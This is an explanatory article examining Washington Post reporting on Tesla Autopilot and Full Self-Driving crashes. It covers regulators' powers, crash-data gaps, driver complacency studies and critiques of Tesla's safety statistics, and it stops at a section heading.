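# What Faiz Siddiqui's Tesla reporting shows about deploying autonomous systems at scale

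## The reporting and the systems it covered

Faiz Siddiqui is a technology reporter at The Washington Post who has written about Tesla, Elon Musk's electric-car company, since about 2020. Between 2022 and 2025, he and various colleagues published a series of reports on crashes involving two Tesla products, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). Both products steer, brake and accelerate a car while a human driver supervises. Tesla put such technology on American roads much faster than any other large carmaker. Its crashes have therefore become a test case for how a company should release an automated system that works most of the time, and who should check it. Any answer based on those crashes depends on what the two products do, what regulators can do about them, and what the reporters established.

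### Siddiqui and his beat

Siddiqui came to the subject after nearly four years covering transportation for the Post's local section, including the Washington Metro's efforts to rebuild itself after a fatal accident at L'Enfant Plaza station. The paper then moved him to technology to cover Uber, Waymo and Tesla, along with automation in factories, hospitals and offices, according to its announcement, which Talking Biz News reprinted. In February 2024 he joined the business investigations team to keep reporting on Musk's companies (Roush, 2024, *Siddiqui joins Washington Post biz investigations team*). A year later he moved to covering the Department of Government Efficiency, the federal cost-cutting body that Musk oversaw (Roush, 2025, *Washington Post tech reporter Siddiqui to cover DOGE*). He was still at the paper on April 2, 2026, when its front page carried a story by him and Elizabeth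 Dwoskin about the stock-market filing of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company (The Washington Post, 2026).

St. Martin's Press published his book, *Hubris Maximus: The Shattering of Elon Musk*, in 2025. Much of it concerns Tesla and its dealings with regulators. In one episode, Musk falsely tweeted in 2018 that he had the funding to take Tesla private, which led the Securities and Exchange Commission to intervene and Musk to lose the chairmanship of the board. According to the Publishers Weekly review, the book argues that Musk routinely overpromises and underdelivers. The crash reports make narrower claims, mostly about particular collisions and federal records, and a reader can accept them without accepting the book's view of Musk, or vice versa.

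### What Level 2 means

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated driving into levels from 0 to 5 by how the driving is divided between the human and the car. Autopilot and FSD are both Level 2, meaning the car continuously controls both steering and speed. The human must watch the road for hazards, such as a stopped fire engine or a truck pulling out, judge whether the car is responding properly, and take over at once if it isn't. The car may give no warning that it has missed something. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions and alerts the human when it needs help. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis such as Waymo's, the system needs no human driver within the area and conditions its makers chose.

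The levels describe how the car and the driver share the work of driving, though they are easy to misread as a scale of skill. A Level 2 car might drive across a city for an hour without the driver touching anything, but it would still be Level 2 because its maker relies on the driver to catch its next mistake. Responsibility is divided the same way. In its manual for the 2018 Model 3, Tesla repeatedly tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and drivers must accept Tesla's terms before they first turn on Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers.

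Tesla has not always described the technology this modestly. In 2016, Musk told reporters that Autopilot was "probably better than a person right now". In 2023, a Tesla lawyer told a California jury that it "is basically just fancy cruise control". Both remarks appear in *The Final 11 Seconds of a Fatal Tesla Autopilot Crash* (Thadani, Lerman and colleagues, 2023), the Post's October 2023 reconstruction of the crash. The lawyer's description is much closer to what Level 2 means. It is harder to say which description a typical buyer had in mind, and several lawsuits have depended on that question.

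### Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and where they work

Autopilot, the simpler product, combines cruise control that adjusts to the car ahead with steering that holds the lane. Tesla designed it mainly for highways, released it in 2015, and made it standard on new cars in April 2019. FSD also responds to traffic lights and stop signs, makes turns, and follows a route on nearly all roads. Tesla gave a small group of owners an unfinished "beta" version for city streets in October 2020 and opened it to everyone in North America who had bought FSD in November 2022.

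Tesla no longer sells Autopilot. It stopped including Autosteer in new cars in January 2026, and it offers FSD, under the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised), only by subscription. Tesla reported 1.74 million active subscriptions in October 2026, including people who had bought the software outright (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*). Customers must still supervise the software. Tesla's target for unsupervised driving in their cars is the second quarter of 2027, only for cars that join its Robotaxi fleet and only inside fixed zones (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

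People often confuse Autopilot with FSD, and carelessness is only part of the reason. In 2016 Tesla recorded a promotional video for FSD that showed a car driving itself through California streets. The video was on Tesla's website around the time that Jeremy Banner, the driver in the October 2023 reconstruction, bought a car with Autopilot. His family's lawyers argued that Tesla's "marketing does not always distinguish between these systems". Federal crash records don't always show which system was involved either. Kelley Blue Book, the car-pricing company, noted in its account of the Post's 2023 crash count that for some incidents nobody knows which of the two was running. So some crashes that newspapers list under Autopilot may have involved FSD.

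A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions its engineers designed it for, such as the type of road, speed, weather and light. In court, Tesla's lawyers said roads with cross-traffic were outside Autopilot's domain because the system could not reliably detect vehicles moving across its path. But drivers could still turn Autopilot on there. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who has studied the safety of self-driving cars for more than 25 years, told Thadani and colleagues that some users will assume that if a system turns on, it should work on that road. He also said that drivers are responsible for understanding the technology's limits. A manufacturer can describe the domain in a manual and rely on drivers to respect it, or it can program the system so that it can't be turned on elsewhere. Robotaxi companies enforce the domain in software, and Tesla plans to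 do the same with its unsupervised cars by confining them to mapped zones.

### Two agencies with different powers

Two federal bodies deal with these crashes, and journalists sometimes confuse them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the regulator. It writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, investigates possible defects, and can require a manufacturer to recall its cars. In 2021 it also ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. It does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet the standards, which cover brakes and the placement of lights in detail but offer little guidance on software. Tesla therefore didn't need a regulator's permission to widen access to FSD in 2022, as CarAdvice's *Tesla’s semi-autonomous driving tech killed 11 people in the US* pointed out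 to its Australian readers.

NHTSA can investigate a product that is already on the road. In one filing it cited 58 incident reports of Teslas breaking traffic laws while using FSD, according to an Associated Press article on the PBS website. In September 2026 Karl Bode of Techdirt described a new investigation into whether Tesla's Cybercab robotaxis in Austin meet federal standards. The agency also publishes safety ratings, and in May 2026 it said that recent Model Ys were the first cars to pass its new benchmark for driver-assistance features. Such ratings are information for buyers, and a car can be sold without a good one.

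The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, decides on their probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot order a recall, impose a fine or write a rule, so a company or a regulator may leave its recommendations unanswered. Its influence comes from the quality of its investigations and from what it publishes. The published material matters a great deal to reporters because Tesla typically does not give outsiders access to crash data from its cars. The NTSB's file on Banner's death, for example, included the car's internal log.

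### The Post's reports

The Post got its first national numbers from NHTSA's 2021 reporting order. In June 2022, *Teslas Running Autopilot Involved in at Least 273 Crashes in Past Year* (Siddiqui, Lerman and Merrill, 2022) used the agency's figures to report 273 crashes over roughly twelve months. In June 2023, Siddiqui and Merrill (2023) counted 736 crashes in NHTSA's data since 2019 involving Teslas in Autopilot mode, far more than the public had known about. Seventeen people died in those crashes. Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, noted that the article also addressed the counterargument that Autopilot saves lives because people make more and deadlier errors when they drive unaided. The crash count cannot settle that dispute because it doesn't include miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

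The next report examined one death instead of the national total. In October 2023, Trisha Thadani, Lerman, Imogen Piper, Siddiqui and Irfan Uraizee reconstructed the 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which Banner's Model 3 drove under a truck's trailer with Autopilot engaged. They had hundreds of court documents, dashcam photographs, the NTSB's diagrams and a surveillance video from a nearby farm that no other outlet had obtained. They built a three-dimensional model of the highway from map data and satellite images, then moved the car through it at the speeds recorded in Tesla's log. They left Banner out of the animation because nobody knows what he was doing in the last seconds.

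Their main finding was that braking 1.6 seconds before impact could have prevented the collision. They based this figure on stopping distances that *Car and Driver* magazine had measured for a similar car. At nearly 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 160 feet in 1.6 seconds. A human driver would have needed to see the truck somewhat earlier to have time to react. The calculation supports the claim that the crash was avoidable, but it doesn't establish whether Banner or Autopilot should have avoided it. Thadani and colleagues reported that the family's lawyers blamed the technology for failing to brake or warn, while Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash.

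In December 2023 the Post extended its inquiry to other roads for which Tesla had not designed Autopilot. Using federal databases, legal records and other public documents, a team that again included Thadani, Siddiqui and Lerman identified at least eight fatal or serious crashes on such roads. Tesla replied at length in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety*, dismissing the cases as anecdotes from plaintiffs' attorneys that involved "significant driver misuse" and citing its own mileage figures against them. The objection has some force, because eight crashes that reporters chose for their severity cannot show how often Autopilot crashes. They are better evidence that drivers could and did use the system where it was not meant to work, which Tesla concedes by calling this misuse.

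Most of the later reports covered single crashes. In February 2024 the same three reporters and others, drawing partly on the account of a passenger who survived, described a 2022 crash in Colorado that may have been the first death involving FSD. A Post story that month, quoted in Goldbach (2024), updated the national count. Automakers had reported more than 900 crashes of Teslas using driver assistance since 2021, at least 40 of them with serious or fatal injuries. That total and the earlier 736 cover different periods, so the difference between them is not a growth rate. An April 2024 report revisited a 2018 crash. In August 2025 the Post reported that a hacker had recovered data from a fatal crash after Tesla said it did not have the data.

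"Siddiqui's Tesla reporting" is shorthand for work by a team at the Post. Thadani's name comes first on the Banner reconstruction and Siddiqui's fourth of five, and two researchers and several editors also contributed. Merrill shared the byline on both of the early crash counts.

The arguments also predated the Post's reporting. Kushner's *Paint It Black* recounts that the NTSB warned Tesla to restrict Autopilot after Joshua Brown died in a similar collision with a truck in 2016. In 2021 the board's chair publicly criticized the company for letting drivers use the system in unsuitable places. David Rosenthal's blog post *Elon Musk: Threat or Menace Part 3* (2023) called the Banner reconstruction an extraordinarily detailed piece of forensic work, but Rosenthal had by then been writing for two and a half years about the danger Teslas posed to other road users, and had been in a near-accident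 when one stopped for no reason on a bridge. The Post gave critics like these evidence more than ideas: national counts, a second-by-second account of one crash, and documents that few people outside the lawsuits had read.

Critics draw five lessons from this record. They argue that companies should not test unfinished systems on public roads with their customers as the safeguard, and that people stop paying attention when they supervise a machine that usually works. They also argue that manufacturers should not keep control of crash data, that a software update can be too weak a remedy to be called a recall, and that regulators act too late if they wait until the cars are on the road.

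## Testing on public roads with customers as the safeguard

In *public beta testing*, a company releases unfinished software to its customers and learns about the faults from their ordinary use. A fault in a photo app may annoy the customer, but a fault in FSD can injure someone unless the customer corrects it in time. Companies developing robotaxis have generally trained and paid safety drivers to sit in test cars and take over when something goes wrong. Tesla gave that job to owners who had bought the software and were mostly using it for ordinary trips.

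Musk called the few owners who received the beta in October 2020 "expert and careful drivers", according to Axios' *We're all guinea pigs for Tesla's latest self-driving tech*. They had paid $8,000 for the FSD package, and the price was about to rise to $10,000. Tesla warned them on the touchscreen that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". The beta had about 2,000 testers by September 2021. Tesla then admitted more owners after monitoring their driving and judging them safe. Musk had planned a wide release by the end of 2020, but Tesla didn't open the beta to all buyers until November 2022. *Tesla worker killed in fiery crash may be first ‘Full Self-Driving’ fatality* (Thadani, Siddiqui and Lerman, 2024) reported that about 400,000 customers had it by February 2024.

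### The case for a public beta

The argument for testing this way rests on three premises:

1. Some dangerous situations are so rare that a company will meet them only if a great many cars drive in ordinary conditions.
2. An attentive driver who can take over at any moment keeps that driving safe.
3. Automated driving will save many lives, so delay costs lives.

Musk has argued for the first premise directly, writing that it is "impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions with internal QA" (quality assurance, the company's own testers). In 2023 he added that Tesla tests as much as it can in simulation, but that reality is far more complex. This is plausible, and few engineers would dispute that simulations leave things out. The premise supports driving a great many miles, but doesn't by itself establish who should drive them. Paid testers could cover the same roads at a much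 higher cost.

Tesla turned the third premise into a moral claim when it answered the Post in December 2023. It wrote that, given its data on lives saved, it would be "morally indefensible" not to offer its systems to more consumers. This reply conflates two arguments. If the system already makes driving safer, Tesla should sell it for that reason, and the testing is an added benefit. Selling it is much harder to justify if it isn't safer yet, because people are hurt now for benefits that others will get later. Tesla's reply made the first argument, based on crash rates for Autopilot. The FSD beta was closer to the second case, at least at the start, since Tesla itself was warning customers about what the software might do.

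### Training and consent

The first objection is that customers don't know how to supervise the software. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a coalition that includes self-driving companies, told Axios that it was dangerous to use untrained consumers to validate beta software on public roads. Owners had the touchscreen warning and the manual, but no training in when to intervene. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) see a failure of informed consent even for the driver, who accepts responsibility for a system without fully understanding its limits. They cite interviews with 103 users of Autopilot and the FSD beta, some of whom knowingly got around the attention checks while others misunderstood them.

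Training doesn't guarantee that a safety driver will pay attention. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a trained safety driver at the wheel. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the driver looked up with less than a second left. Prosecutors later charged the driver with negligent homicide. Still, an employer can choose its drivers, limit their hours and take them off the road. Tesla did some of this while it was screening owners, but it gave up control over who was admitted when it let every buyer in.

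The other objection is that people outside the car, such as cyclists, never agreed to take part in the test, while Tesla owners at least click "accept". Axios described these other road users as "unwitting subjects" of an experiment. But requiring their consent would also rule out learner drivers, who are acceptable because a public authority has set conditions for them on everyone's behalf. The better complaint about the beta is that no authority had set such conditions for Tesla's testers.

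William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman argued in a 2021 JURIST essay, *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?*, that the FSD beta was Level 4 testing and that states should regulate it as they regulate other companies' self-driving tests. Under SAE's standard, a feature's level depends on its "production design intent", so a system that its maker intends to be Level 4 is Level 4 during testing, even though a human supervises it and even if it drives badly. Tesla's website said FSD was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla, however, told California that FSD was a Level 2 feature.

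Both descriptions could be right under a distinction the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith draws in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*. He separates the *functional* level, what the developer assumes the system can do now, from the *aspirational* level, what the developer hopes it will eventually do. FSD was functionally driver assistance and aspirationally an automated driver. Smith thought California's testing law covered FSD because the law must apply to immature systems that still need a human, or it would have nothing to regulate.

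Smith disagreed with Widen and Koopman, writing in JURIST, about what followed. California lets a manufacturer test with employees, contractors or other people it designates, and Smith counted Tesla's selected customers as designated testers. Widen and Koopman replied in effect that designees drive the manufacturer's cars, whereas these people were driving their own, so Tesla was deploying an autonomous vehicle without a permit. Smith also acknowledged a weakness in the argument from design intent, which was that the edition of the SAE standard cited in California's regulations did not contain the crucial passage about test drivers. The argument is still persuasive as an account of what Tesla was doing, because calling customers beta testers and using their driving to develop a driverless car amounts to testing one.

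### Automation complacency

This would matter less if the second premise held, because a careful amateur who catches every mistake is good enough. But *automation complacency*, the decline in a person's watchfulness when supervising a machine that usually works, is a reason to doubt that drivers stay that careful for long. With each uneventful mile, the driver learns that watching was unnecessary. Better software produces more of these miles, which leaves the driver less prepared when it fails.

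This can happen without the driver misunderstanding anything. Tesla stressed in its reply to the Post that the driver in one fatal crash, in Key Largo, knew he was responsible for the car, but a person can know that and still look down. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* quotes Musk as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users, and that the problem is "more one of complacency" than of ignorance.

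Casner, a NASA researcher, told Scientific American that a driver has about one second to react when something appears in front of the car, much less than a pilot usually gets. David Rosenthal writes on DSHR's Blog (2026) that drivers also get less practice at taking over as the technology approaches full autonomy.

Electrek's *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD, exposes supervision problem* asserts that FSD becomes more dangerous as it improves. The rate of uncaught errors is the software's rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the fraction the driver misses, so the claim holds only if that fraction rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. To use invented numbers, if the software errs once in 100 miles and the driver misses one error in 1,000, there is one uncaught error per 100,000 miles. If the software then improves to one error in 1,000 miles, but the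 driver relaxes and misses one in 50, there is one uncaught error per 50,000 miles, twice as many as before. If the driver instead misses one in 200, the rate falls by half. Complacency always reduces the gain from better software, but whether it cancels the gain entirely depends on how fast attention falls, which experiments would have to measure.

### How a car checks the driver

The older of the two kinds of driver monitoring Tesla has used is a torque sensor in the steering column, which registers the small turning force of a hand on the wheel. If it detects nothing for a while, the car shows a reminder, then sounds alarms, and finally slows to a stop and locks the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip. Because the sensor measures only force, a driver can prevent these warnings by nudging the wheel while reading a phone, and may trigger them by watching the road with a relaxed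 hand.

A cabin camera follows the driver's face and eyes, which is much closer to measuring attention. Sunglasses and darkness can defeat it, and it can't detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. Designers also have to decide how long a glance is too long. Under the United Nations rule for new systems, the car must warn a driver who looks away for more than five seconds. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 220 feet in that time.

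### Experiments on driver attention

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, and MIT's AgeLab gave a 2020 Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation and recorded them for a month (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, *Finding windows of opportunity*, 2025). They drove a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%.

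The drivers had learned the timing of the alerts. They looked away more and took both hands off the wheel more around the alerts, then responded just quickly enough to stop the alarm. A carmaker looking only at the second figure might think they were becoming more careful. The sample is small, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the percentages could easily differ in another group. Still, the drivers clearly responded to the alerts, which suggests that alerts requiring the right behavior might produce it.

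A companion study suggests the problem extends beyond Tesla. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) followed three groups, 29 people in all, driving Volvos for four weeks. All three groups were more distracted with the automation on than without it. Two became more distracted over the month. The third, recruited because its members drove a lot on highways, was distracted for more than 30% of its automated driving time from the start.

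*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a well-known 2019 MIT study by Lex Fridman and others, is evidence against this. It examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations". It judged the driver "functionally vigilant" in all of them, meaning that the driver anticipated the problem or responded in time. Musk publicized the finding. Edward Niedermeyer, writing in The Drive, objected that many of the participants were Tesla owners recruited partly through fan forums, that others had passed screening and received extra training, and that the data contained no crashes. The study also drew its sample from disengagements, so it would miss a long lapse in attention during which nothing went wrong.

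A second MIT group used data from the same program and got less reassuring results. They studied where drivers looked around 290 disengagements. Daily Quiddity (2021) reported that 22% of glances away from the road lasted longer than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4% with it off.

These findings can be reconciled. In *MIT Study*, the Slashdot contributor Rei summarizes the 2019 data as showing that about nine in ten responses were anticipatory, meaning the driver saw trouble coming and dealt with it early. A driver can do that at a confusing junction and still take long looks at the touchscreen on an empty stretch of road. The 2019 study is therefore decent evidence that drivers handle trouble they can foresee, but much weaker evidence about how they handle a failure that comes without warning after weeks of good performance.

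Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, tested that kind of failure in a Munich simulator. In their first experiment, 22 people made five city drives with a system that did all the driving, while a camera-based monitor enforced the five-second rule. Near the end of the fifth drive, the car failed to respond to a construction barrier and gave no warning. At the local speed limit, drivers had nearly six seconds to react from the first sign of trouble. For eight of them the remaining margin fell below 1.5 seconds, and two hit the barrier. The collision rate shouldn't be applied to real roads, because simulators carry no real danger and the participants were mostly young men, with a tablet with games and video within reach. The experiment shows that drivers can pass a modern gaze check and still miss a failure.

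A second group of 23 drove the same route with a system that regularly alerted them when it reached its limits and handed back control. They trusted it less, and Nkusi and colleagues conclude that such limits keep drivers monitoring the system and help them intervene better. That would also help explain the 2019 result, since the researchers suggested that Autopilot's visible imperfections might have kept drivers alert. If so, their reassuring finding may not apply to the better system Tesla sells now.

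### Tesla's attention rules since 2025

Tesla has improved its sensing of drivers while relaxing some of its demands on them. The December 2023 recall added more alerts, and version 12.4 of FSD brought strict camera monitoring that could trigger warnings for even short distractions. Musk then promised that Tesla would relax its demands on drivers in version 14. According to Tesla Magz's *Musk pushes texting on FSD as software grows*, he said at the November 2025 shareholder meeting that Tesla would look at its safety statistics and within a month or two "allow you to text and drive".

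On December 4, 2025, a user asked Musk whether version 14.2.1 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) already allowed texting while driving. "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," Musk replied. Longport's *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving's ability to let you text and drive* describes a road test in which the car tolerated phone use in lighter traffic and issued alerts in heavy congestion. EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025) pointed out that texting at the wheel remained illegal in 49 states and that the driver remained liable. Five attention violations could still get a driver suspended from FSD.

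According to BASENOR's *Tesla Admits Driver Monitoring Change Was Never Documented*, an update that began reaching owners in June 2026 improved eye tracking, including through sunglasses and in poor light, partly to cut unnecessary prompts. Better tracking is a real gain, but letting drivers text is hard to reconcile with Tesla's case for customer supervision, which assumes that drivers are paying attention even though a person writing a message isn't.

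### Two drivers

Hans von Ohain, a recruiter at Tesla, used FSD on nearly every drive. One afternoon in 2022, he and a friend, Erik Rossiter, set out to play golf near Denver. On the mountain curves, he repeatedly had to pull the car back on course. On the way home, the car left the road, hit a tree and burned, killing von Ohain. The autopsy found a blood alcohol level of 0.26, more than three times the legal limit.

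Rossiter told emergency responders that the car had been driving itself. Police found no skid marks, and Tesla reported to NHTSA that a driver-assistance feature had been in use shortly before impact. But the fire destroyed the car's data, and Tesla told police it had received none over the air. NHTSA couldn't tell whether the feature was FSD or Autopilot, and the state patrol closed its investigation without deciding whether FSD had played a role. Tesla did not answer the Post's questions. It has long said that drivers must control their cars and that it isn't liable for drunken driving.

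Because von Ohain had drunk so much, the crash is weak evidence about complacency, though his widow did tell Thadani and colleagues that with FSD on "you relax". It is better evidence about relying on customers as the safeguard. Ed Walters, who teaches autonomous vehicle law at Georgetown, observed that von Ohain had corrected the car safely when sober. He did so on the way out, but he was drunk on the way back, and nobody was in a position to stop him from testing the software.

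Raffi Krikorian was about as well prepared as a customer can be, because he used to run Uber's self-driving division, where his team trained safety drivers. In the fall of 2025, after three years of what he calls flawless miles, he was taking his children through a Bay Area neighborhood with FSD on. During a turn, the wheel jerked and the car slowed unexpectedly. He took over, and the car hit a wall. He suffered a concussion, but the children were unhurt. Krikorian (2026) says in *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, his essay for The Atlantic, that he doesn't know enough to claim that Tesla's technology crashed the car.

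Krikorian's hands were on the wheel, so he would have passed a torque check. He thinks he had lost the driver's running sense of the situation, which he writes takes people five to eight seconds to recover. That range is too precise, since measured takeover times vary enormously with the circumstances, but there is support for the general point that drivers need time to recover. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied 2,031 real takeovers in which a car with driver assistance was closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system disengaged than in the five seconds before. However, their data cover several makes and leave out turns like Krikorian's, and a human driving unaided also needs time to brake.

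Siddiqui also cites an IIHS finding that drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month with adaptive cruise control. But this figure probably comes from a group of ten Range Rover drivers whom the institute later left out of its corrected analysis, as the note on IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) explains. Their cars controlled speed but didn't steer. The corrected analysis still found that ten Volvo drivers, whose cars did both, were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month.

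Krikorian thinks the same thing happens with AI generally. People check a chatbot's answers closely in the first week and paste them in unread by the third, he writes, and the chatbot sounds equally confident when it is wrong. When the error surfaces, the user gets the blame. He calls this the "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, because the human absorbs the blame for a failing system as a car's front end absorbs a collision. He bases the comparison with chatbots on experience and cites no experiments. He argues that companies should share the cost when they design products that invite complacency. In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD agreed to pay for damage from crashes involving its self-parking feature, and he takes this as proof that a company can choose to do so.

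## What the crash data show and what they leave out

Experiments can show that drivers' attention fades, but measuring how often a collision follows requires crash records. The American records have three large gaps. Federal crash counts don't include the miles driven, companies can withhold the most useful parts of their reports, and the manufacturer often holds the best evidence about a crash.

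### The reporting order

Most public numbers come from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021. Until then, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's sources of timely crash notices were limited and varied from one manufacturer to another. For a Level 2 system such as FSD, a company must report a crash if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an airbag, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". The company must report the crash whether or not it agrees that its system was at fault, and even if it has only learned of the crash from a lawsuit or news story and hasn't verified it.

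NHTSA amended the order for the third time in April 2025, and the changes took effect on June 16. NHTSA notes that companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle was towed, but they still have to report a robotaxi crash for that reason. In May 2026 the agency decided to keep the amended order and asked the White House budget office to approve it for another three years, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It also plans to write the order into its regulations.

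The data are a poor basis for comparing manufacturers. A Tesla can send crash data to the company within moments, but a manufacturer with less connected cars may hear about a crash only if the owner complains, and may never learn that the driver-assistance system was on. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* counts nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes, about 85% of the industry's Level 2 reports. That share partly reflects better reporting and heavier use, since Electrek believes Tesla's systems cover more miles than any other manufacturer's.

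### Counts without miles

The Post's 2023 count of 736 crashes and 17 deaths since 2019 drew on these reports. Eleven of the 17 fatal crashes had happened since May 2022, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Tesla Autopilot Behind More Crashes*. In a Twitter post reproduced in Common Dreams' *Tesla Leads Industry for Crashes and Deaths Involving Driver-Assistance Tech*, Siddiqui wrote that crashes had "nearly tripled in the past year". But this seems to compare two running totals, 273 in June 2022 and 736 in 2023. At most 463 crashes can have been new, which is still a steep rise at about 1.7 times the earlier total.

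Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and former NHTSA safety adviser, told the Post that Tesla was having "more severe — and fatal — crashes than people in a normal data set". George Mason University's *Washington Post quotes Missy Cummings on Tesla's Autopilot* adds that the number of deaths relative to crashes concerned her, and that she thought the wider release of FSD was a likely cause of the increase. There were 17 deaths in 736 crashes, a ratio of 2.3%. This figure is hard to compare with others because the order filters out most minor collisions, which would raise the share of deaths whether or not driver assistance was in use. A fair test would apply the same filter to crashes without driver assistance.

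More Teslas were on the road and more owners were using the software, which the Post's analysis acknowledged, according to Newser's *Tesla Autopilot Crashes Way More Common Than Thought*. The number of crashes equals the crash rate multiplied by the miles driven, so if miles grew by the same factor of 1.7 as crashes, the rate didn't change. That is quite possible for a period in which Tesla opened the FSD beta to every buyer in North America. *More Tesla Crashes*, a summary of the Post's findings, stated that the "rate" of incidents had risen, but the federal data can't show whether the rate rose, fell or held steady.

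NHTSA could close this gap by requiring companies to report mileage, but in May 2026 it declined to. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects and said it could ask for mileage in a follow-up investigation. That is reasonable for finding defects, since a crash in which a car drives under a trailer should be investigated however many miles the fleet has driven. But without required mileage reports, the public has no independent crash rate for any company.

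The totals also depend on which crashes are counted. The Post counted 736 Tesla crashes out of 807, while CarAdvice found 754 out of 916 in NHTSA's published data for a shorter period. Duplicates may explain part of the mismatch, because several reports can describe one crash. In 2024 NHTSA reported a much lower figure, 467 crashes and 14 deaths, from its defect investigation of Autopilot. It had excluded crashes with too little information, crashes in which another driver was at fault, and crashes in which Autopilot was not in use. The Post had counted every reported crash involving a Tesla with driver assistance on.

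NHTSA cautioned in 2023 that a system's involvement in a crash doesn't mean the system caused it, as TechYes' *The Washington Post takes a close look at Tesla Autopilot crash statistics* noted. The 2024 investigation came closer to identifying causes, finding a pattern of inattentive drivers combined with shortcomings in Tesla's technology, according to Hawkins, a transportation editor.

### Tesla's safety statistics

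Tesla publishes crash rates, and its executives use them to promote the software. In July 2025 its chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car on FSD was "10x safer". The following May, Reuters (2026) examined the method behind the claim and had 11 traffic-safety researchers review it. Ten said the statistics amounted to misleading marketing. Tesla did not respond to the news agency's detailed questions.

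Tesla's largest error was comparing different kinds of crashes. It counted its own crashes only when an airbag went off, but compared them with federal figures for all tow-away crashes, many of which are too mild to trigger an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation with airbag crashes on both sides, and the factor of ten fell to about three. He warned that this didn't mean FSD was three times safer, because the method had other flaws.

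Comparing overall crash rates can mislead if the comparison ignores the mix of roads. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every car has 0.25 crashes per million miles on highways and 1 per million miles in cities, with or without the system. If 90% of the miles driven with the system are on highways, its overall rate is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325 crashes per million miles. If miles driven without it are split evenly between highways and cities, the rate is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625. The system looks almost twice as safe, although it doesn't change the crash rate on either kind of road.

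Tesla's tenfold safety claim included Autopilot, which drivers use mainly on highways. In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation and lowered its claim to seven times safer, but it still compared crashes counted by airbag deployment with crashes counted by towing. If that mismatch inflates the new figure as much as it did the old one, correcting it would reduce the claim to a little over two times safer. Tesla's data show that drivers also use FSD mostly on highways, so some of the remaining advantage probably comes from the type of road.

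Teslas are also newer than the average American vehicle, at 4.1 years old compared with 12.8, and nearly every manufacturer has recently added features such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on within the five seconds before it. If a driver takes over and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla's figures leave out the crash, though it would fall within NHTSA's 30-second window. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), that a severe crash may destroy the car's communications before it can send Tesla any data.

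Even after all these corrections, the figures would still describe a person and a car working together, and the person can switch the system off when the traffic looks difficult. A good result would support selling FSD as driver assistance, but it would be weak evidence that the car can drive itself.

The known flaws mostly favor Tesla, so the true ratio is probably well below seven, though it may still be above one. Outsiders can't calculate it because Tesla keeps the underlying crash data secret. Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for road type, and works with outside researchers to publish the results in peer-reviewed journals.

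Tesla also gave these statistics to road authorities in the Netherlands and Sweden, according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026). In the United States, NHTSA referred Reuters' questions about Tesla's claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment and has brought no enforcement action against the company. The senators asked NHTSA to require mileage, road types and the data behind any public safety claim.

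### Redacted reports

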